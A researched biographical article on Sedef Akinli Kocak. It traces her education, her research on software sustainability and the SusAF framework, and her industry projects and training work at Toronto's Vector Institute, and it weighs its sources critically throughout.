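# Sedef Akinli Kocak: education, research and career at the Vector Institute

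## Education and posts: what the career records show

Sedef Akinli Kocak is a researcher in sustainable software and the Director of Applied AI Projects at the Vector Institute, a non-profit AI research institute in Toronto. The institute's staff page listed her under that title on 1 December 2026. She studied chemical engineering and management in Turkey and the United States, worked for two Turkish public bodies, and earned a doctorate at Ryerson University, renamed Toronto Metropolitan University in 2022. Before her current post she directed Vector's professional development, its AI training for people already in work. Some of her papers give her surname as Akinli Koçak, and it also appears as Kocak alone.

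The Vector Institute opened in 2017 to keep AI researchers in Canada and to help companies and hospitals use their work. Its *Annual report 2025-26* counts 57 faculty members and 1,488 researchers in the wider community. Governments pay the largest share of the costs. According to the institute's *2024-25 Financials*, revenue in the year to March 2025 was C$36.9 million, including $14.1 million from the federal government, $8.1 million from Ontario and $9.1 million from companies. Most of the company money comes from industry sponsors, which range from Canada's largest banks, Google and NVIDIA in the top tier to AI start-ups in the lowest. In return, sponsors can join collaborative projects, consult Vector researchers one-to-one about a business problem, send staff for training and recruit through Vector's job platform, according to the institute's *AI’s possibilities, potential and applications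 are evolving rapidly*. The founding sponsors have extended their support to 2027, and Academica's *Vector Institute renews partnership with industry sponsors* values industry's commitment at around $40 million.

### Education

Akinli Kocak's first degree was in chemical engineering, at Ankara University. The only source for it is *Sedef Akinli Kocak Ph.D*, a profile on The Org, a third-party website that publishes organisation charts and career summaries. The profile gives the year 1993 but doesn't make clear whether she entered or graduated then. Entry is more likely, since a four-year degree begun in 1993 would have ended shortly before her master's in chemical engineering at the University of Maine, which The Org dates from 1999 to 2001.

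She also holds an MBA from Ankara University, in management and organisation according to The Org, which dates that degree to 2001 as well. She could have earned degrees in Turkey and Maine in the same year, but one of the dates may be wrong, or 2001 may be the year she started the MBA. The Org's text has other signs of careless assembly. For instance, it describes her as having "returned" to Ryerson in 2012 but mentions no earlier time there. The two master's degrees themselves are better supported. In Toronto Metropolitan University's *Dr. Sedef Akinli Kocak*, a first-person biography she wrote as a doctoral candidate, she names both degrees and universities, without years or subjects.

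Akinli Kocak did her doctorate in Ryerson's Environmental Applied Science and Management programme, from 2012 to 2017 according to The Org. First-hand documents are consistent with those years but don't establish when she started or finished. *Green Software Development and Design for Environmental Sustainability*, her 2013 doctoral paper, gives the programme and Ryerson's Data Science Laboratory as her affiliations. Her university biography, in which she still calls herself a candidate, lists committee work for conferences in 2016.

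The sources differ slightly on the subject of her doctorate. The Org says it focused on data science and analytics. In her university biography, she describes research on the sustainability of software, especially in requirements engineering, the stage of development that defines what a system must do and the constraints it must meet. The Org's description seems to reflect the laboratory more than the thesis. The laboratory's founding director, Ayse Bener, was a specialist in software analytics who, according to Ryerson University, came there in 2010 from Boğaziçi University in Istanbul.

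Akinli Kocak did part of her doctoral work in Turkey. *Postcard from Turkey*, her report for Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that funds research placements, describes three summer months at Galatasaray University in Istanbul on a Globalink Research Award. She worked under Gülfem Isiklar Alptekin, a computer science professor, met local technology companies and tested analytical models on data from a decision analysis research centre. It was the first collaboration between the Canadian and Turkish groups. The report is undated, but in it she mentions presenting the preliminary results afterwards at a workshop in Sweden. *Evaluation of Software Product Quality Attributes and Environmental Attributes*, her paper with Isiklar Alptekin and Bener, was published at that workshop series in Karlskrona on 26 August 2014, so the stay was probably that summer.

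The Org also lists many shorter courses, for which it is again the only source. Several concern teaching: two certificates in 2014, one of them from the UK's Staff and Educational Development Association, an instructional skills workshop in 2015 and a Ryerson course on teaching adults online in 2020. The later ones tend towards business and AI products, and include a 2022 certificate in business design thinking from the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management and a 2023 certificate from MIT Professional Education in designing and building AI products and services. Teaching adults and advising companies on AI both became part of her work at Vector, so the list is at least consistent with the rest of the record.

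### Earlier posts and teaching

Akinli Kocak worked for the Turkish state before she moved into research. Her profile on The Org lists her as a project specialist at the Privatization Administration, which prepares and carries out sales of state-owned companies and property, and as a data and research specialist at the Information and Communication Technologies Authority, which regulates telecommunications. The profile gives no years for either post, and her university biography and later talk biographies mention neither. Courses listed on the same profile loosely suggest that she held the posts mostly in the 2000s. She studied European Union law and translation at Ankara University in 2004 and EU negotiation techniques there in 2007, then took a spreadsheet course with Skills for Change, a Toronto charity, in 2011.

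Her teaching is better documented. In her university biography, she wrote that she had been a lecturer at the University of Toronto's School of Environment. According to The Org, she taught special topics in environment and energy. Her use of the past tense in the biography indicates that she had finished that job while still a doctoral candidate, by about 2016. The Org also lists a research fellowship at the University of Toronto, but gives no dates or subject.

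At Ryerson she was a graduate research assistant in the Data Science Laboratory and later taught. The Org calls her a "Senior Lecturer and Supervisor". *Sedef Akinli Kocak*, a speaker biography that the Turkish AI association TRAI published for its 2023 summit, lists her as a part-time lecturer and supervisor in data science and analytics. The part-time description is safer because it fits the full-time post she already held at Vector by then, and because she or her employer presumably supplied the biography.

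The Org is the only source for two further posts that link her doctorate to her work with industry. One was as an "Industry Academic R&D Project Developer" at SOSCIP, an Ontario consortium that brings university researchers and companies together on projects needing advanced computing. Judging by the title, she helped set up such projects, which would make this post the closest forerunner of her job at Vector. The other was as an AI advisor to Responsibli. The Org does not give dates for this role or explain what Responsibli does, and she may have held the role alongside another job.

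According to the 2023 TRAI biography, she served on a committee advising the board of Compute Ontario, which coordinates the province's research computing, and advised the University of Toronto's continuing education school on developing an AI programme. *Sedef Kocak*, a 2024 speaker biography from Clean AI, reports her appointment as adjunct professor in Ontario Tech University's Trustworthy AI Lab. Adjunct posts are normally secondary, and her main job remained at Vector.

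### Titles at the Vector Institute

Akinli Kocak started at Vector as a project manager for applied AI projects, in which Vector staff and sponsor companies try out recent AI methods on practical problems. She then became a senior project manager, then acting lead for professional development, then director of professional development. The Org lists this sequence without dates. The TRAI biography supports part of it and has a fuller version of the second title, "Senior Project Manager & Technical Translator". It describes the job as engaging industry partners on applied AI projects but does not define "technical translator", which usually means someone who explains technical methods to business staff and business problems to technical staff.

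The first firm date is October 2022. RE•WORK, a company that runs AI conferences, published a list of women in Canadian AI on 10 October, and a copy that ProPakistani (2022) posted five days later lists Akinli Kocak as a director. Another copy, on Blog Pakistan, gives her full title, director of professional development. She had therefore taken the post by mid-October 2022, and possibly well before.

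She was Director, Professional Development for nearly three years, and possibly longer. The Vector Institute's annual report for 2024-25, released on 22 July 2025, lists her in that post and as impact and sustainability lead for the Global AI Alliance for Climate Action, a project connecting Vector's researchers and engineers with climate groups (Vector Institute, 2025). By 24 May 2026, her Vector Institute profile page, *Sedef Akinli Kocak*, gave her title as Director of Applied AI Projects. She changed posts at some point in those ten months, returning at a higher level to the kind of project she had started on.

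The Org still lists her as director of AI professional development, but the latest item in its profile is from 2023. Toronto Global, the Toronto region's investment agency, also uses the older title in an undated article, *The Vector Effect*. Neither is good evidence that she still holds that post, because Vector's own pages are first-hand and more recent. It is less clear whether she also gave up the training work. Nobody on the December 2026 staff page has "professional development" in their title, so Vector may have renamed the training or moved it into another job, possibly her current one.

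Vector's staff page lists about twenty people with "director" in their title. Akinli Kocak is not on the leadership team in the 2025-26 annual report, which includes Cameron Schuler, the vice president in charge of her department, Industry Innovation. Within the department, Craig Stewart is executive director of applied AI programmes, Ali Taiyeb is director of partnerships and ecosystem, and Warren Ali and Michiel Vos are directors of industry development. Other departments have their own partnership directors, so it would be wrong to call Akinli Kocak Vector's director of partnerships. She has run projects and training with partner companies, but mostly other people at Vector recruited and looked after those companies.

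### Awards

Her speaker biographies mention three honours. The 2024 edition of TRAI's *Sedef Akinli Kocak* repeats the 2023 text in full, and the Clean AI biography closely paraphrases its sentence on awards. The three biographies are in effect one source, probably Akinli Kocak herself or Vector, so their agreement does not corroborate the honours.

Her best-supported honour is a place on RE•WORK's Canadian list, *Top 25 Women in AI*, which RE•WORK's *WomenInScience* dates to 10 October 2022. ProPakistani's copy puts her at number 14 in a column headed "Rank". RE•WORK introduced the list as a selection of women who deserved recognition and did not mention a ranking, so the number may be only her place in the running order. The company published the list ahead of its own Toronto summit and told readers they could hear many of the women speak there. Her inclusion is a sign of visibility in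 the Canadian AI industry more than a judgement on her research.

The second is a nomination for the 2022 Women of the Year award of DMZ, a start-up incubator at Toronto Metropolitan University. DMZ (2022) reported nearly 600 nominations from across Canada, so a nomination was not rare, and her biographies do not mention a win. The third is being a finalist for a 2023 Women in AI award for North America. Her biographies are the only evidence for this.

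## Research on sustainable software: what the papers show

Akinli Kocak studies how software affects the environment and society, and her research began with energy. Software largely determines how much electricity hardware uses, because it sets how hard the processor and disks work. In her 2013 doctoral paper, she noted that most work on greener computing had focused on hardware instead. Developers routinely traded one quality of a program against another, but seldom made energy use or emissions a requirement. The international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC 25010, left out sustainability. She also warned of a rebound effect, in which new features use up the energy saved by earlier improvements.

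### The doctoral project

She wrote the paper for a doctoral symposium and asked for advice on narrowing her research questions. Bener was her supervisor and Isiklar Alptekin her co-supervisor. She wanted to know how to measure how green a program is, which requirements would lead developers to greener software, and how those requirements relate to existing quality standards. She limited the project to environmental effects to keep it manageable, although she held that software is sustainable only when its economic, social and technical sides are also in balance.

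She planned to measure how new features change a program's energy use, ask practitioners to weigh environmental criteria against quality, and then build a model to help developers choose between conflicting requirements. Her papers from 2013 and 2015 report the measurements and questionnaires, but not a finished model or the final conclusions of the thesis.

The measurements used DB2, IBM's database software, which can compress the data it stores. Compression reduces reading from disk but gives the processor more work, so its net effect on energy was not obvious. Akinli Kocak and her colleagues loaded one gigabyte of data onto a laptop, ran 240 standard business queries for about two hours, with and without compression, and compared the electricity used per unit of work. Compression reduced it, though the paper doesn't give the size of the saving.

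A follow-up experiment added other features that speed up queries and compared six set-ups. This time there was no consistent relationship between better functionality and energy use, and the features had a larger effect together than separately, so developers would have to measure each combination. Akinli Kocak acknowledged that a laptop tuned to save power differs from a company's servers, but still thought the results could extend to them. That is doubtful, particularly for compression, because one gigabyte could largely fit in the laptop's memory, whereas a big database has to keep reading from disk.

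### Weighing the environment against quality

For the second part of the plan, she used the Analytic Network Process, a method that turns paired comparisons into numerical weights. Ten software experts at four companies compared eight criteria, four for quality and four for the environment. The environmental set received a weight of 0.86 out of 1. Within it, energy consumption had the highest weight at 0.35, followed by carbon dioxide emissions at 0.24 and the time a green investment takes to pay off at 0.23. Among the quality criteria, efficiency had the highest weight at 0.34.

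The experts had to say which set of criteria mattered more for developing green and sustainable software, and anyone who accepts that goal will probably favour the environmental set. The 0.86 therefore doesn't show that they would put the environment ahead of quality in an ordinary project. The order within each set is more informative, although it comes from only ten people.

A larger survey followed in 2015, with Akinli Kocak as first author. For *Integrating Environmental Sustainability in Software Product Quality*, she, Işıklar Alptekin and Başar Bener questioned 53 practitioners at seven companies in Turkey, most of whom worked in development or quality assurance. The survey ran for eight weeks at Galatasaray University on a Mitacs Globalink grant, so it probably came out of her research stay there.

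The three researchers took six qualities from ISO/IEC 25010, including reliability, security and usability, and added energy efficiency and resource efficiency as environmental criteria. Resource efficiency is how economically a program uses memory, processing, storage and network capacity. Respondents rated from 1 to 9 how important each quality was with respect to the environmental criteria.

The survey produced correlations and regressions, whereas the 2013 exercise produced a ranking. With energy efficiency in mind, respondents who rated reliability highly also tended to rate security highly (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match) and compatibility with other software low (−0.53). The six quality ratings together accounted for about 67% of the variation in the ratings for energy efficiency and 83% for resource efficiency. Akınlı Koçak and colleagues concluded that performance,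 usability, reliability and functional suitability (how well a program does what its users need) were important indicators for environmentally sustainable software.

These figures describe practitioners' opinions, so they don't show whether more reliable programs use less power. The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent in places. According to the text, reliability has the largest effect on energy efficiency, but the table lists a larger coefficient for usability (0.83 against 0.47) without marking it as statistically significant. The survey is fair evidence that practitioners saw links between quality and energy, but it only weakly supports conclusions about which links matter most.

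### Conflicts between kinds of sustainability

Akinli Kocak's next paper, *Framing Sustainability as a Property of Software Quality*, went beyond energy. It appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, in September 2015, according to the references in *Sustainability in Software Architecture* (2022). She was the second author, after Patricia Lago and before Ivica Crnkovic and Birgit Penzenstadler. They divided sustainability into four dimensions: economic (preserving capital and value), social (maintaining communities), environmental (protecting natural resources) and technical (keeping a system usable as conditions change). In their method, developers list what a system must do well, assign each requirement to a dimension, and draw links to show where one requirement supports or conflicts with another.

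One of their two cases is DriveNow, a car-sharing service in Munich. Its main requirement, an economic one, was that many people use it. For that it needed a well-designed app with reliable GPS, which uses energy. But sharing should mean that people need fewer cars, which saves the energy of making them. DriveNow also earned money by showing off new cars around the city, which could reverse that saving if people who saw them decided to buy one.

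The case illustrates three orders of effect, a distinction that runs through much of her later work. First-order effects come directly from making and running a system, such as the energy the GPS uses. Second-order effects come from what people do with the system, such as sharing cars. Third-order effects are the wider changes that follow when many people use it for a long time, which here might include more car production. The second- and third-order effects are the most likely to matter, and a team that looked only at the app's energy use would miss them.

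DriveNow's developers had considered the economic dimension first and the technical one second. A community of users formed within months, but the app had no features to help them carpool. The company also hadn't looked at greener options for its servers or simulated the effect on traffic and parking. Its electric cars involved a trade-off, because drivers needed training, which costs money, to get the environmental benefit.

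The article gives firmer numbers for its other case, the software that controls paper mills. Water use fell from 200–300 cubic metres per ton of pulp in 1970 to less than 50, while the number of employees at Swedish plants fell by over 75%. The remaining jobs required more education. According to the article, retraining people is partly the job of local government, so the environmental gain came with a social cost outside the company.

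The DriveNow case doesn't include figures for the energy saved or used, so it can't show whether the service helped the environment. *Framing Sustainability as a Property of Software Quality* acknowledges the same limit in the method, which lets developers record how requirements affect each other but leaves them to work out the effects themselves.

### The Karlskrona group

A group formed in 2014 and named after the Swedish town of Karlskrona also stressed that software has effects far beyond its own energy use. In *The Karlskrona manifesto for sustainability design* (2014), thirteen researchers argued that designers are responsible for the long-term consequences of their systems, even when those consequences are hard to measure. They wanted developers to consider sustainability in every project, whatever the software was for. They added an individual dimension to the four dimensions, covering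 a person's health, education, skills and access to services. They also rejected the idea that sustainability is one more quality to balance against others, a position that is in tension with the trade-off models in Akinli Kocak's doctoral work.

Akinli Kocak's biography on Clean AI's website calls her "the co-founder" of the Karlskrona Alliance for Sustainability Design, the network that grew out of this work. The evidence for that is mixed. She signed the manifesto as a researcher at Ryerson, but her name is twelfth of the thirteen. The first ten names are in alphabetical order and the last three are out of order, which suggests that she joined slightly after the original ten.

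Christoph Becker, the first signatory, also describes himself as a co-founder. In *Sustainability Design*, he dates the initiative to 2014 and describes how it grew into an international research network, but doesn't name the other founders. *Sustainability Design and Software* (Becker, Chitchyan and colleagues, 2015) presented the manifesto at a leading software engineering conference, and Akinli Kocak is not among its seven authors. She was clearly an early member and helped to launch the manifesto. Whether that makes her a co-founder depends on how broadly the group uses the word, but "the co-founder" overstates her part.

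### The Sustainability Awareness Framework

The manifesto set out principles but no method for applying them. Members of the group spent most of the following decade developing one, the Sustainability Awareness Framework (SusAF), which helps developers anticipate a product's effects while they can still change its design. Akinli Kocak is fourth of nine authors on *Requirements Engineering for Sustainability* (Duboc, Penzenstadler and colleagues, 2020), the main early account of the framework. She is fifth of ten on *Lessons Learned from Developing a Sustainability Awareness Framework for Software Engineering* (Betz, Penzenstadler and colleagues, 2024), which reviews the whole project.

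At the centre of SusAF is a set of questions. Experts from the Karlskrona Alliance proposed topics, commented on each other's suggestions and then met in small groups to settle disagreements. They chose five topics for each dimension:

| Dimension | Topics |
|---|---|
| Social | Sense of community; trust; inclusiveness and diversity; equality; participation and communication |
| Individual | Health; lifelong learning; privacy; safety; agency |
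| Environmental | Materials and resources; pollution; energy; biodiversity and land use; logistics and transport |
| Economic | Value; customer relationships; supply chain; governance and processes; innovation |
| Technical | Maintainability; usability; adaptability; security; scalability |

Company workshops in the trials lasted three to six hours. Participants first describe the product and the effects they already know about. A moderator then asks the questions, such as whether the system changes how far people travel or how much they trust each other. To identify long-term effects, the moderator may ask them to imagine millions of people using the product for decades. The group looks for chains in which one effect causes another, then decides which effects are threats or opportunities and what to do about them. A written report follows.

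A diagram shows the most important chains, with a slice for each dimension and three rings for the orders of effect, starting with immediate effects at the centre. Duboc and colleagues use the home-rental platform Airbnb as an example. It lets owners rent out rooms, which is an immediate technical effect. Owners then earn 55% more than they would from typical long-term letting, which is a second-order individual effect. In the outer ring, fewer homes remain for long-term tenants, rents rise and neighbourhoods gentrify.

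The trials involved 208 students and 64 practitioners from 43 companies. Of the practitioners, 49 attended 90-minute introductory sessions on SusAF and 15 took part in full workshops at five companies. At four of those companies, Betz and colleagues counted the effects that participants knew about before the workshop and the total after it. The count rose from 3 to 137 at the software company Visma, from 4 to 153 at Datamatrix, which works on irrigation pumps, from 2 to 144 at the driver-training centre Premier Park, and from 7 to 72 at the aviation company Jeppesen-Boeing.

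These numbers show that the questions prompt people to think of many more possibilities, but the comparison overstates the framework's effect because the earlier figures came from a short summary of what participants already thought, while the later ones came from hours of prompting and analysis by the researchers. A long list can also contain effects that are trivial or will never happen. There is less evidence of practical use, though six months after its workshop Premier Park was using the report to plan a new product and look for partners.

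The student trials compared students from two years at universities in California and Finland. The 2018 students used only the diagram, while the 2019 students also had the questions and interviewed people about their chosen systems. The 2019 students identified more effects than the 2018 students, by 10% in California and 80% in Finland. They classed 35% of the effects as negative at both universities, up from 17% in California and 2% in Finland.

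But the 2018 students found about twice as many chains of effects as the 2019 students, and longer ones. This was the only result that directly contradicted the researchers' expectations, and it matters because SusAF is supposed to reveal long-term consequences through these chains. Duboc and colleagues suggest that the questions left too little time for chains, and note that they had told the 2019 students to draw only the most interesting ones. They also accept that the framework's design may be at fault.

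SusAF relies on its participants' judgment at every step. About 70% of the people whom the 2019 students interviewed were stand-ins without particular expertise, and the researchers could not check whether the predicted effects were correct. The students' own teachers had helped create the method, which may have made the students' feedback kinder. SusAF also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Participants can use it to predict that an app will increase energy use, but measuring the increase would take tests like those in Akinli Kocak's DB2 experiments.

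### Towards data science and AI

Her affiliations and stated interests show her move towards data science and AI more clearly than the subjects of these papers do. She was in Ryerson's Data Science Laboratory by 2013, but her doctoral papers used energy measurements, decision weights and regression, not machine learning. In her Toronto Metropolitan University biography, she listed software engineering, data analytics and machine learning as research interests, and data science among the subjects she wanted to teach.

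By 2020 she was publishing as a member of the Vector Institute. Her two SusAF papers from Vector are about software in general rather than AI in particular, and most of her co-authors on them had also signed the Karlskrona manifesto. Her 2025 study, like her first experiments, is about the energy used by software, in this case large language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text.

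## Industry projects and training at Vector: what the programme documents show

Akinli Kocak's work at Vector has been mostly organisational. She worked first on projects with sponsor companies, then on training for professionals, and now works on projects again. According to TRAI's 2024 biography, she led three large projects, on natural language processing (NLP, the computer analysis of human language), computer vision and privacy-enhancing technologies. The NLP project has the fullest records, including a technical report on which she is one of two corresponding authors.

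### The natural language processing project

Google released BERT, then one of the most advanced language models, in 2018. Developers trained it in two stages. In pre-training, the model learned general patterns of language from a large amount of unlabelled text by predicting missing words and whether one sentence followed another. In fine-tuning, developers adapted it to a task such as answering questions, with far fewer, labelled examples.

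Companies could use Google's trained model, but it had learned from Wikipedia and books, whose language differs from that of contracts, medical papers or financial news. Many wanted to continue the pre-training on text from their own field, but this was expensive. The larger version of BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. That is small by today's standards, but according to Vector Institute's *How Thomson Reuters uses NLP to enable knowledge workers* (2020), pre-training typically took days on hardware that most organisations couldn't afford.

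Vector started its project in June 2019 to help sponsors recreate such models, according to the Vector Institute (2020). It ran for 12 months in three phases. Akinli Kocak, Ba and colleagues, in *Harnessing the Power of Natural Language Processing (NLP)*, the technical report of December 2020, count 60 participants: 23 Vector researchers and staff and 37 technical employees of 16 sponsors. The sponsors were:

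- banks and insurers: BMO, CIBC, Scotiabank, TD, Intact, Manulife and Sun Life
- technology and information companies: NVIDIA, Thomson Reuters, ROSS, Tealbook and Wattpad
- others: Deloitte, PwC, the investment firm Georgian and the mining technology company Goldspot Discoveries

Participants formed 11 working groups, met weekly and shared a cluster of 528 graphics processors (GPUs). The aim was to give companies practice in building and running these models, not to beat the best published results.

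The Thomson Reuters article from April 2020 gives a different number, "25 industry participants". This probably means people, not companies, in which case it doesn't conflict with the 16 sponsors. The number of people could then have grown to 37 by the end of the project. Participants often left and were replaced, and a new group on COVID-19 formed in early 2020.

### What the working groups found

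Several groups tested whether extra pre-training on specialist text was worthwhile. In medicine, one group trained BERT further on about 200 million sentences from medical abstracts, and another compared the result with ordinary BERT. Ordinary BERT was better on average at picking out names, such as those of diseases. The medical version was slightly better at identifying relationships and answering questions, but not by enough to convince the second group that the extra training was worthwhile.

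The results in law were better. A group from Thomson Reuters trained BERT further on 9,000 American legal agreements, which improved performance by an average of 8.5% on three of four tasks. The group also tried replacing BERT's vocabulary with one drawn from legal text, since only 36% of the entries matched. The new vocabulary helped slightly when they trained a model from scratch, but continuing from Google's trained model worked better. BMO's group built FinanceBERT to summarise financial text and judge its sentiment. The model's results were similar to those published for other such models.

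Other groups looked at the computing itself. Akinli Kocak and colleagues give the costs as hardware and time, not money:

| Experiment | GPUs | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with extra training on medical abstracts | Up to 4 | 895 hours for one pass through the text | Partly reproduced the published findings |
| Larger BERT, trained from the beginning | 256 | 12 days | 81–83% on a question-answering test, against 90.9% for Google's |
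| English-to-French translation | Mostly 4 | About 10 weeks | Score of 9.3, against 37.5 in the original study |
| English-to-German translation | Mostly 4 | About 12 weeks | Score of 3.44, against 28.3 in the original study |

The 12-day experiment was the main technical achievement. The group used widely available GPUs and made training on them more efficient by splitting up the data, doing some calculations at lower precision and having the machines exchange updates less often. This made the training feasible for a university or a mid-sized company, though the model was eight to ten points less accurate than Google's.

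The group's translation scores, which measure how closely a model's output matches a human translation, were far below those in the original study. The group had about half as many GPUs, each much less powerful, and didn't know how long the original researchers had trained their model. Adding hardware didn't always help. When a group training a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, went from one machine to two, the time spent before the training calculations rose from 24.4 to 149.6 seconds, partly because communication between the chips was slow.

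The COVID-19 group submitted four entries to a public competition to help doctors search about 120,000 scientific articles. Akinli Kocak is the sixth of seven authors on a paper from this work. The paper describes a system that generates question-and-answer pairs from the articles for medical experts to check, and selects which pairs to show them so that they have fewer to review.

That paper is the only sign that she worked on the models. The technical report's list of working-group members doesn't include her. The paper lists its six authors alphabetically, so her place as first author doesn't indicate a larger share of the work. But she is a corresponding author, which suggests responsibility for the project as a whole, and she presented it at the 2020 Toronto Machine Learning Summit, according to Vector Institute's *Vector Talks at TMLS 2020* (2020). All of this fits her job as a project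 manager in her early years at Vector.

The report's general conclusions are sometimes more positive than its results. For example, its list of best practices calls specialist pre-training "very effective", although the medical groups could not confirm this. The organisational lessons are more convincing because they include what went wrong. Participants from different companies found it hard to form groups with people they had just met. They had little time to spare, and the large weekly discussions could be overwhelming. The organisers responded with introductory material for newcomers, better documentation and short progress meetings. They also advised future projects to look for early successes.

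### What the companies reported

Thomson Reuters was one of three sponsors that described what they gained. Khalid Al-Kofahi, its former head of AI research, said the company had used what it learned to make versions of BERT for law and tax, and was exploring how to put some of them into products. He thought competitors could safely work together on the project because they all needed to train large models cheaply, and each could then adapt the solution privately.

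BMO's Stella Wu had no NLP experience before she proposed the financial version of BERT. According to the Vector Institute's *With Vector, BMO trains a new leading-edge deep learning model for Finance* (2020), she and Vector researchers added over 182 million financial terms, with their contexts, to the training data. BMO planned to use the model to analyse market sentiment. Its head of AI capabilities, Yevgeniy Vahlis, said that working with Vector helped the bank keep specialists.

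Manulife's account is the most specific. Woods (2020), in *The Genesis of Manulife's NLP Academy*, reports that the insurer founded a team of NLP specialists a few months after joining the project. The team ran a four-day course for Manulife's data scientists from around the world, and the company trained BERT on its contact-centre records to find out what frustrated customers. Manulife also hired Faiza Khattak, a researcher its staff had worked with on the medical models. Those models had shown little clear benefit, so the company seems to have gained more from the skills and contacts than from the results.

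Vector published all three accounts, and all three companies pay to sponsor it, so these are success stories rather than independent evaluations. None compares accuracy, costs or revenue before and after the project, and none mentions Akinli Kocak. The accounts are reasonable evidence that the project taught people useful skills but weak evidence of its commercial value.

### Computer vision and privacy

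The computer vision project applied AI to images and video. It brought together 15 Vector researchers and staff and 14 technical employees of sponsors for ten months, according to Vector Institute's *Computer Vision* (2022). Akinli Kocak is one of seven people named on the Vector project team, which combined project managers and AI engineers. The report dates the launch to the summer of 2019, but the sentence giving that date is almost identical to one in the NLP report, so the date may be a copying error.

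The number of sponsors also varies. The report's cover lists eight, while the text names seven, omitting Thomson Reuters. The likely reason is that the company contributed without having anyone in the working groups, since its one representative appears only under "other contributions".

The groups worked on five uses:

- finding defects in manufactured parts
- identifying buildings in satellite images and obstacles on roads
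- detecting traffic hazards in dashcam footage
- marking areas that surgeons should avoid during gallbladder operations
- recognising actions in videos with few or no labels

For the manufacturing work, a group trained models to compress and rebuild pictures of defect-free parts. These models rebuild defects badly, so the errors show where a defect is. This is useful in a factory because engineers don't need examples of every possible fault. Each model took about four hours to train on one GPU, much less than the language models needed.

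According to the Vector Institute's *Computer Vision Technical Report details insights from industry-academic collaborative project* (2022), the work was a step toward an automated defect detection system at the manufacturer Linamar. Thales worked on detecting obstacles, a problem it also faces with its autonomous trains. Neither example includes results from actual use.

The privacy project addressed a different problem. Banks and hospitals often can't share the data that would improve their models. The project covered three main techniques. Federated learning trains a shared model across several organisations while each keeps its own data. Differential privacy adds random noise to data or results, which makes it hard to learn anything about one person from them. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on data without decrypting it.

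*Vector researchers help institutions ensure privacy and confidentiality when sharing ML models* (Gormely, 2021) described plans for a three-day bootcamp, an intensive practical course where companies, health organisations and public bodies would explore the techniques and build basic prototypes that they might later use. Vector also gave them code and demonstrations, including a system that lets organisations get help from each other's models without revealing their data.

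Sponsors were later due to present their prototypes at an online event on Wednesday 28 September, according to the Vector Institute. The year was probably 2022, when that date fell on a Wednesday. In its description of a 2026 seminar for business leaders, the institute said that companies were still slow to adopt these technologies. Akinli Kocak's name doesn't appear in any of these documents, so her biographies are the only evidence that she led the privacy project.

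### Professional development

The professional development courses that Akinli Kocak later directed ranged from beginner introductions to technical training for specialists. NORCAT's *Vector FastLane*, a list of training for smaller companies, includes a basic introduction to AI, an Excel-to-AI course for people who already analyse data, and more advanced courses taught by AI experts.

Most of the training was short and practical. Vector Institute's *Frequently asked questions about Vector’s Professional Development offerings* describes a three-day workshop on managing AI projects and seminars of up to an hour and a half on industries such as manufacturing, finance and logistics. People who completed a workshop received a certificate. Vector didn't teach general business skills such as communication or leadership.

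The University of Toronto's *Department of Computer Science, Vector Institute launch technology upskilling program* describes short machine learning qualifications that the university and Vector offered to people moving into software or machine learning jobs, with teaching by faculty from both institutions. The University of Waterloo's *WatSPEED and Vector Institute collaborate to accelerate AI adoption in Canada* describes a one-day online course for non-technical staff on managing AI projects, which Vector and the university piloted in June 2025. The Waterloo pilot took place while Akinli Kocak was director. Many of the other course descriptions are undated, and they don't show which courses she designed, taught or only oversaw.

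For 2024-25, the Vector Institute reported 32 industry partners, more than 50,000 hours of "knowledge transfer" to sponsors and more than 5,300 people trained. It also held over 160 events and workshops for industry. The 50,000 hours presumably count each attendee's hours separately, since that much teaching time would average about 300 hours per event.

A year later, the Vector Institute reported 94,000 hours but almost the same number of people trained, 5,343. Either people attended for much longer or Vector changed what it counted. Both years' totals cover the whole institute, including events run by other teams, so they don't measure Akinli Kocak's own contribution. They also don't measure how much people learned or whether they used it.

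Staff from Hitachi Rail practised finding unusual patterns in sensor data, a skill they need to predict when equipment will fail. OMERS, a large Canadian pension plan, sent more than 100 employees to Vector sessions. One session helped it explore a gateway, a single controlled route for staff to use language models.

### The climate alliance

Akinli Kocak's work on the Global AI Alliance for Climate Action combined her interests in AI and the environment with her connections in Canada and Turkey. Vector and the Turkish Informatics Foundation launched the alliance in April 2024. The foundation takes part through Be Node, a platform that works with local climate groups. Be Node's co-founder, Ceren Zeytinoğlu Atıcı, said that these groups most lacked technical support, which Vector's researchers could provide.

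Vector Institute's *New global climate action initiative harnesses Canada’s AI expertise* (2024) names Akinli Kocak as lead for impact and sustainability, Vector's Deval Pandya as technical lead and Zeytinoğlu Atıcı as lead for the project overall. The Clean AI biography credits Akinli Kocak with spearheading the project at Vector. That may be accurate for Vector's part of the work, but she shared leadership of the alliance.

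The alliance invited proposals from climate organisations in the summer of 2024, matched them with Vector researchers and chose five teams. In November, the teams attended a workshop in Istanbul, where they defined their technical problems and worked out what data they still needed. Akinli Kocak moderated a panel at the accompanying summit. That month she was also invited to speak about AI and climate action at COP29, the United Nations climate conference.

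Vector Institute's *Global AI Alliance for Climate Action funding announcement* (2025) lists three funded projects, one of which combined two of the teams:

- **Renewable energy:** managing the flow of electricity in a Swiss community that produces some of its own power
- **Seasonal change:** improving the collection of data on plants and animals, using 19 years of observations by volunteers in the United States
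- **Heatwaves:** predicting extreme heat in different parts of the world, with partners in Canada and Kyrgyzstan

The announcement doesn't give the size of the grants. Preliminary results were due in May 2025, so the announcement shows that the alliance had funded research, but not that the research had helped the climate.

### Recent applied AI projects

Akinli Kocak now directs Vector's applied AI projects, several of which have recently concerned AI agents, systems that use software tools and take several steps towards a goal. Linamar sent a team to a bootcamp on agents after testing an idea with simple tools. Dana Sharp, the director of its robotics business, said the bootcamp helped the company move beyond experiments to systems it could use more widely.

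In summer 2026, Vector ran a bootcamp on testing the reliability of AI agents. Companies designed tests for their own agents, built the test data and were due to present the results on 31 July, according to Vector Institute's *Agentic AI Evaluation 2.0 Bootcamp Showcase Day*. The documents on these bootcamps don't name Akinli Kocak. Given her title, she probably oversees at least some of them, but Vector also has an executive director of applied AI programmes, and Akinli Kocak may have taken up her post after the earliest bootcamps.

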